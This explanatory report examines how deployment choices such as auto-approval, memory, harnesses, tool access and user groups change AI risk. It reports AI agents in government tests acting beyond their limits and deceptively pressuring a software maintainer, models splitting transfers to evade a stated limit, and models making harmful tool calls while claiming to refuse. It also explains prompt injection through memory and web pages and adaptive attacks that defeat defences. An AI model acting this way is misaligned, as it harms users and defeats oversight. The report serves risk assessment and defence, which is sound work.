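Removing a human check makes a model's mistake more likely to cause harm. Suppose the office worker's model writes a letter quoting a client $1,400 for a job that should cost $14,000. If she reads the letter before it is sent, she can correct the price. If the model sends it directly, the client may accept, and the firm has to do the job at a loss or go back on its quote.

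How much risk this adds depends on how well the check worked. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can prompt its user to approve individual actions. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans, so an automated classifier reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of these requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of these commands, while 13.6 per cent of the testers refused them. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

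Anthropic had a product decision to defend, and the testers may have been less careful in a test environment than with their own files. But the gap is large, so a person approving every action may be a very weak safeguard for an assessor to rely on.

### Longer runs

A longer run gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simplified case in which a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never corrects itself. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is then p^t. With p = 0.99, it completes 10 steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. The chance drops below one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999.

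Real models don't fit these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the problem.

Agents can also correct their own mistakes, especially when they are alerted to them. *ASIWorld* (2026) tests agents in a simulated survival environment, where most eventually recovered from explicit errors. They had more trouble carrying out long plans and remembering details when no error message prompted them.

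Silent errors are therefore the main danger during a long run. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, and even leading models corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the documents' content by the end. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) explains how one early error can spread. An agent might leave out a filter, save the resulting table and treat it as correct from then on.

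When an agent runs for longer, it is more likely to make a harmful mistake, and people are less likely to catch the mistake in time. Suppose a company has an agent refund everyone affected by a billing error, and the agent doesn't filter the customers by date. The letters, payments and account entries it produces overnight are all consistent with one another, because they come from the same wrong list. Someone watching might have noticed that the list was far too long.

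The scaffold also affects how often this happens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that finishing such a task increasingly depends less on the model and more on the software around it, including how that software catches failures. A company could therefore make an agent less reliable by replacing its scaffold, even if it kept the same model and tools.

### Memory and many copies

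Without memory, a fault usually ends with the session. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, uses a simple model in which the agent retrieves material from its memory of earlier sessions before each new session, then updates that memory when the session ends. An instruction planted in memory during one session can therefore affect the agent's actions in a later one.

Microsoft (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button also carries an instruction for her assistant to remember a certain cloud provider as the best for large companies. Weeks later, having forgotten the blog post, she asks the assistant to compare providers, and her company signs a contract worth millions with the one it recommends.

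Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all ordinary businesses trying to promote themselves. Microsoft did not establish how many of the prompts worked, and success varied between assistants and over time. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be made to store false memories, which could influence their later behaviour after the original source was gone.

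When an agent keeps memory between sessions, one attack can raise the chance of a harmful attempt in every later session. A tester who starts each trial with an empty memory won't see this. The risk is hard to avoid by configuring the memory differently because, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving material more freely helps agents with long tasks but exposes them to more attacks.

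Running many copies of a system increases the number of uses. Sharkey and colleagues count how widely a system is distributed as an affordance, including how many people it interacts with and how far others have built it into their own systems. More copies can also mean less supervision of each. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to.

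Copies of a model also tend to fail together. If a tax authority changes the layout of a form, a thousand copies may all put the same figure in the wrong box that week, whereas a thousand bookkeepers would make different mistakes on different days. The authority would find a thousand wrong returns at once much harder to deal with than the same number spread over a year. Multiplying the number of uses by an average severity doesn't account for this difference.

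### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Features that are fairly safe on their own can be dangerous together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it out.

Suppose the office worker's firm reviews three proposed features separately. One reviewer approves a model that can read client files but takes instructions only from staff. Another considers a model that summarises web pages, where the worst result seems to be a misleading summary. A third considers a model that sends emails its user has dictated. None of them is careless, because each model lacks something that data theft requires. Without untrusted content, an outsider can't attempt it. Without a way to send data out, the attempt can't succeed, and without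 private data there is little to steal. In each review, one of the factors multiplied to estimate the expected harm from data theft is close to zero, so the expected harm is too. But if the firm then builds a system with all three features, instructions on a web page can cause it to email a client's file to a stranger.

One tool can bring in several of these features, so counting tools doesn't solve the problem. An inbox, for example, contains both private messages and text from strangers. Willison describes a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that supplied all three features. It could read public comments that anyone could post, look into private projects and publish material where outsiders could see it. Users can also combine tools from different suppliers, so there may be no developer who has reviewed the combination.

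Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

If a task requires an agent to process untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally, the agent shouldn't act autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of a spam email containing instructions for an assistant to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this attack by accepting email only from trusted senders, giving the assistant no access to real data, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked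 the draft.

Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, and an attacker might also want an agent to delete or buy something. In a later addition to the post, he objected that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change things as "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still do damage if strangers can direct it. Meta cautions that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and the deletion at PocketOS happened without an attacker.

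Memory creates another difficulty because the rule applies to one session at a time. An agent could read a stranger's web page in one session and open private files in the next, following the rule both times. If the agent has memory, an instruction from the web page can still be in that memory when it opens the files. A company that adds memory to an agent should count the three properties across all the sessions that share that memory.

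The trifecta would matter much less if models reliably ignored planted instructions, and some have become much better at this. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the testers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, and a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. Willison points to a 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers adjusted their attacks in this way against 12 published defences. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

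### Changes that lower the risk

A deployment change can also make a model safer. If the PocketOS token had covered only its intended purpose, the same mistaken command would have failed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. Keeping backups elsewhere would have made the deletion less severe, but no less likely. A company can also limit how often a system is used by releasing it to a few people first.

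Requiring approval can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the testers who approved dangerous commands show that this check can fail. It may work better for a few important decisions than for hundreds of small ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to approve individual actions. Users may have read the plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

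Some changes reduce one factor and increase another. In Anthropic's study, about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands got past the testers and 11 per cent got past the classifier. If those rates held in ordinary use, and the commands that got through were equally harmful, auto mode would reduce the expected harm unless it led agents to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. Some increase is likely, because auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption. Anthropic reports that business-plan users who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. That increase is far less than eightfold, but code changes are a poor measure of how many commands the agents now run with nobody watching.

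## What do tests show when the model is fixed and its tools or reach vary?

Breaking expected harm into factors shows where a new deployment could add risk, but not how much it adds. To measure that, researchers can give the same model the same tasks twice and change only the deployment. Because the weights are identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the deployment. Most of these comparisons measure how well a model completes tasks. Fewer measure whether it still refuses harmful requests, and hardly any measure harm itself.

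### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives best scores of 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

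The harnesses differed in what Astra could retain. In the Standard harness, it could carry forward notes that it selected. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can keep using it.

Astra's two best scores came from runs with different reasoning-effort settings, but a large gap remains when the settings match. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. Even with effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

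OpenAI ran a similar comparison in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8 per cent on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old text. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text as before.

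OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support that explanation. OpenAI says it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the higher scores are more relevant to someone assessing those products. ARC Prize still reports the Standard results because they allow models from different companies to be compared under the same minimal conditions.

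A tester who had used only the Standard harness might have concluded that Astra was mediocre at learning unfamiliar systems. A customer could have made that conclusion false by changing two settings. Stix and colleagues' definition of capability assumes the best possible elicitation, so by that definition Astra already had the capability and the test failed to bring it out.

### Scaffolds on ordinary tasks

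Scores on puzzle games that reward memory may be unusually sensitive to the harness, but developers of coding agents had already noticed that scaffolds matter. The developers of SWE-agent, a 2024 system, treated the interface between the model and the computer as something to design in its own right, as *Mingbird* (2026) notes. Later scaffolds improved on SWE-agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when xAI's own scaffold replaced SWE-agent.

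Removing tools can make an agent more capable. In another example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, success on a set of agent tasks rose from 80 to 100 per cent when the number of tools fell from 15 to 2. A rule that only counted new tools would miss this kind of change.

The size of the effect varies widely between studies. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one study in which five harnesses on the same model were 27.4 points apart and another in which the gap was 4.9 points. *Mingbird* cites differences of up to 28 points for the same model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

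Some of these gaps may have little to do with how good the harness is. In the study with the 27.4-point gap, one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Chance also affects scores, because an agent can succeed on a task one day and fail on it the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* points out that researchers rarely rerun the same model in the same harness to see how much the score varies by chance.

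*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 retail customer-service tasks in several scaffolds. The largest change in one model's score between scaffolds was 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four tasks. The noise in a single trial was 0.133, or about two tasks. With so few tasks, chance could account for about half of the largest change.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, looked for a scaffold effect and didn't find a clear one. It measured time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, which generates several possible actions and executes only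 the highest rated.

METR repeatedly resampled its results to judge whether the differences were real. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in Claude Code barely changed its result.

One likely reason is that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, even though nobody was there to reply. The result is good evidence that an expensive commercial scaffold doesn't necessarily beat a simple one, but METR didn't test what happens when a scaffold deprives the model of something it needs, as the Standard harness did with Astra's reasoning. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*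 reports a larger effect for Opus 4.5, with a gap of 9.5 points between Claude Code and another harness.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and found mixed evidence on whether harnesses affect stronger models less. If they do, the problem might disappear as models improve. By one measure of success, stronger models varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.73. This pattern disappeared when the researchers counted only tasks with full marks, which gave a correlation of +0.16.

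Researchers also disagree about how large these effects are compared with the effect of model choice. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard for agents and argue that, in some cases, asking which scaffold someone is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model. Both can be right, because an effect that is small on average may be very large for a particular model and task.

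### Following a bank's rules

A model's scaffold, or harness, can affect how well it follows rules as well as whether it completes a task. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models complied with banking conduct rules in five harnesses, using 156 cases for each combination. One harness added a reviewer, and another let the model reach the bank's policy only by searching for it.

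Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly with the reviewer but 82.1 per cent when it had to search for the policy. It went from the most compliant of the four models to the least. The harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The harness had a statistically significant effect on two of the four models.

If a bank using a model like Qwen3.8-flash-next moved its policy into a searchable database, the share of cases handled wrongly could more than double compared with a version that had a reviewer, even though the bank might consider the change routine. The bank also couldn't assume that a check on one model would hold for another.

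Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested a simpler rule. They told two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, that no single transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a payment to get around the limit was forbidden. Each model received the same requests with and without a money-transfer tool. In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction. The model refused and cited the limit when it had no tool, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had one.

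With the tool, when requests described transfers as internal adjustments, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 85 per cent of cases and Mistral in 76 per cent. With ordinary requests, Llama did so in 63 per cent of cases and Mistral in none. Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, while Mistral gave such advice in up to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the type of request. The percentages with and without the tool aren't strictly comparable, because one set counts transfers and the other counts bad advice. Still, a test of Llama's advice alone would have revealed none of this rule-breaking.

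### Refusals in chat and with tools

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and do much of their testing in chat. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes an early case in which chat testing gave false reassurance. In the 2024 BrowserART study, a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model had refused the same requests in chat. But people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the browser may not account for the whole difference. Later studies come closer to changing only the tools.

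In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. They kept each task the same but varied the instructions and tools. In the chat version, the model had no tools. In another, it could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in ordinary English. In a third, it was told to use the tools to carry out the task.

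| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

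Every model refused less often once it could see the tools, even though it had been told to reply in words. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools had little consistent effect, so the tools themselves seem to matter. The chat results also give little indication of which model is safest with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but Gemma refused about eight times as often as Llama when they were told to use tools.

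Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the versions differently. Another AI model judged the chat replies, while software looked for the harmful tool calls in the version with tools. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons before it acts might behave differently.

Newer commercial models show the same pattern, but the changes are much smaller. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models answered with and without tools for examining the picture, including tools to zoom in and read text.

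All 11 models failed to refuse a larger share of requests when they had the tools. That share rose from 20.8 to 25.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6 to 16.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. The increase was between 2.3 and 5.2 percentage points for the five commercial models and as high as 12.6 points for the open-weight models.

The smaller effect in this study may reflect better commercial models or less harmful tools, and it isn't possible to tell which from either study. Its tools could only examine a picture or run code on it, so the harm still lay in what the model wrote, while the tools that Rodríguez and colleagues used could carry out the harmful task.

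The picture tools had an effect even when they supplied no new information. Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, and the models still failed to refuse about 34 per cent of the time, the same as with the real zoom. Repeating the user's request and picture just before the final answer led to more refusals in every model. A developer could make that change in the scaffold without retraining the model.

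Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, first in chat and then with tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Of the harmful requests that Qwen3-14B had refused in chat, 52 per cent led to an unsafe tool call, compared with 10 per cent for Command R 7B. Some of this may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once won't necessarily refuse it again.

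Command R's lower figure also offers limited reassurance because, although the model used a tool in only 11 per cent of its responses to harmful requests, it did something forbidden every time it used one. A new scaffold that got it to use its tools more often could make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

Explicit safety reminders helped some models much more than others. With a neutral description of its role, Gemma 3 27B made an unsafe call for 25 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. The reminders cut this to 3 per cent. For Qwen3-14B, they reduced the rate only from 63 to 39 per cent.

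A model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gave open-weight models plain harmful requests and a tool they could choose to use. In 33.6 per cent of the cases where a model made a harmful tool call, the same response contained a refusal. A tester who read only the text would have marked those responses as safe. Cartagena and Teixeira found similar contradictions in six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. However, most of their scenarios involved attempts to trick the model, and they did not run the same requests in chat alone.

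### Attacks through a web browser

Giving a model a browser exposes it to prompt injection from every page it reads. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a pilot version of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios. Without the company's additional safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

The latest figures are much lower. When Anthropic released the agent to all its paying customers in August 2026, its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack from the company's original evaluation succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the additional safeguards. The company then replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks by professional testers.

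On the harder evaluation, attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time without additional safeguards. The strongest safeguards available in November 2025, which included probes that scan web content for likely attacks, reduced this only to 16.7 per cent. For Opus 5, the rate was 3.8 per cent without safeguards and zero with the newer probes and the kind of classifier used in auto mode. With the same protection, 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic considered low in severity.

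These results suggest that Anthropic's progress came from better models as well as better safeguards. The older probes helped Opus 4.5 very little, so a company can't assume a safeguard works just because it's in place. As with the tests of auto mode, though, a rate of zero doesn't rule out attacks that the testers didn't try.

### Agents with more reach than planned

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of its agents had been acting against real people on the live internet. AISI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a simulated network and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside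 the limits of the test.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

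AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they didn't break out of their test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted limits. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An assessment of a deployment can go out of date when the model changes but its access stays the same, as well as when an existing model gains new access, such as a browser.

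Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both cases show that an agent can use access in ways its testers never planned. Neither shows how much the extra access increased the risk, because there were no matching runs in which the same models had only the intended access. An agent without internet access couldn't have contacted the volunteer, but it might still have tried. AISI also removed the filters, so its runs don't show how often the same behaviour would occur with internet access and the usual protections in place.

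### From a test result to a real deployment

Companies often change the model and the deployment at the same time. Between the pilot and general release of its browser agent, Anthropic replaced the models, improved the safeguards, opened the agent to many more customers and let it act without asking for approval each time. The attacks used in the evaluation also changed, so comparing the first and last attack success rates can't isolate the effect of any one change.

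Press coverage can confuse the effect of a harness with that of the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra had used the Provider Adapter harness and Sol the Standard one. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7 per cent, so its lead over Sol was still large but much smaller than in the reported comparison.

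Even a carefully controlled benchmark usually measures task success, which is a poor guide to harm because the same increase in capability could raise the expected harm in one deployment and lower it in another. A model that learns unfamiliar software more quickly may help a thief get into a company's accounts. It may also make fewer mistakes for an office worker whose employer changes its billing program.

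Refusal tests come closer to measuring harm, but they typically count forbidden actions without weighing their consequences. Gupta and colleagues' measure, for example, counts changing a student's grade and sending a fraudulent bank transfer as one unsafe response each. Researchers also wrote the requests, so the results can't show how often real users would make them.

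## How much does it matter who uses the system?

In deployment, users write the requests and decide what to believe and what to do next. Giving the same system to different people can therefore change its risk, even if its tools, instructions and safeguards stay the same.

A device maker that moves a product from prescription to over-the-counter sale will likely need a new 510(k). A prescription controls who can buy the device, but it also usually means that a doctor has examined the patient, considered other illnesses and can step in if the treatment isn't working. When the device is sold over the counter, the buyer has to do these things or go without them.

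### An AI therapist without a prescription

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider an imaginary product. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a therapy device, built on a language model, that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. Doctors would prescribe it to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The committee then discussed three changes that the manufacturer might make, one after another:

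1. sell the device over the counter to people with a diagnosis of depression;
2. let it diagnose and treat depression by itself, in people who have symptoms but no diagnosis;
3. extend it to several conditions related to sadness.

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the committee considered all three changes significantly riskier than the prescription version, with the risk rising at each step. The first comes closest to changing only the users, because the software could stay the same, but the committee would consider it only for mild depression. It wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable way to verify the buyer's diagnosis, and safeguards against other people using the device. The second adds a new task as well as new users, and members thought current AI systems could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect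 suicidal thoughts.

Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, warned the committee against prescription-only rules. In a randomised trial, Therabot's users had strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Jacobson pointed out that many people already use general chatbots for mental health support, so requiring a prescription for a purpose-built one may leave them with something worse. During the trial, however, his team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. An over-the-counter version without that monitoring and intervention would be a different deployment, and the trial can't show how safe it would be.

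The committee was giving expert judgments about a hypothetical product. By the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

### Good models, poor results

There is better evidence on how ordinary people do with a capable model. In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to assess medical scenarios as if they had encountered them at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant.

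The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

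The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When tested alone, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the models did worse in all three groups, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

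The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using a model, but was significantly better at identifying conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the responses from people using models named a relevant condition, that odds ratio would mean just under half of the control group's responses did.

Part of the problem was that participants left out information the models needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants also failed to act on good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so participants were only slightly better than the models at separating the right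 suggestions from the wrong ones.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A developer using standard tests would probably have missed all this. In several cases, a model scored more than 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while participants using it scored below 20 per cent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time, more often than the real participants did. Across scenarios, their scores were only weakly related to those of real people, and for identifying conditions there was no relationship. A company that wants to know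 how well a new group will use its system will probably have to test it with people from that group.

The study has limits. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. The participants read about symptoms, without the pain or fear of a real emergency. No group of doctors used the same models, so the study can't show how much medical training would have helped. It may help less than one would expect. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

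Newer models still make serious errors when tested alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough 8 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 per cent for Grok 4.1. These figures do not measure whether people have become better at using the models.

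A worried user also can't rely on how confident the chatbot sounds. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 psychiatric emergencies in which a chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23. Most patients can't check the advice against their own judgment, as a psychiatrist could.

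### Health advice before and after ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT that can use a person's own health information, on January 7, 2026. OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about their health (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported two days before the launch that health care accounted for more than 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages.

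ChatGPT's users had adopted the new use before the company made a product for it, much like the surgeons who used hernia mesh for prolapse. The launch was still a significant change, because it gave the system access to health information and may have encouraged people to take its advice more seriously.

The first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health came in February. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 per cent), the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

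All 64 of those responses concerned just two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health never recommended care that was too slow. Therefore, 51.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

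The format of the test may also have affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters without asking questions, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the basic versions of the same emergency cases. With the original format, 17 per cent of responses were not urgent enough. The figure was 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21 per cent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter.

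All the free-text answers that counted as errors recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to check something and seek more urgent care depending on the result. Whether this advice is good enough depends on who reads it. A patient who checks her breathing as instructed may be fine, but another may read only the first line. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health or give the advice to patients, so neither study establishes how safe the product is for the people using it.

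Ramaswamy and colleagues found a more worrying problem with the banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide hotline. In their case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Access to health information is one of the product's main features, so that feature may sometimes stop a safeguard from working.

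Companies also make medical chatbots for professionals. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined one that physicians use and, as its title indicates, found it cautious. If anything, consumers need that caution more, because a physician is more likely to notice when advice isn't urgent enough. The two products differ in much more than their users, though, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

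### Children and teenagers

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they assess the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). The agency was concerned that young people in particular might trust a chatbot that communicates like a friend and form a relationship with it.

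The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after deployment, how they enforce age limits, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve their chatbots' characters. A company that had reassessed its system before opening it to teenagers should have had most of the answers on file. The FTC issued the orders for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so they are not evidence that any of the seven companies had broken the law.

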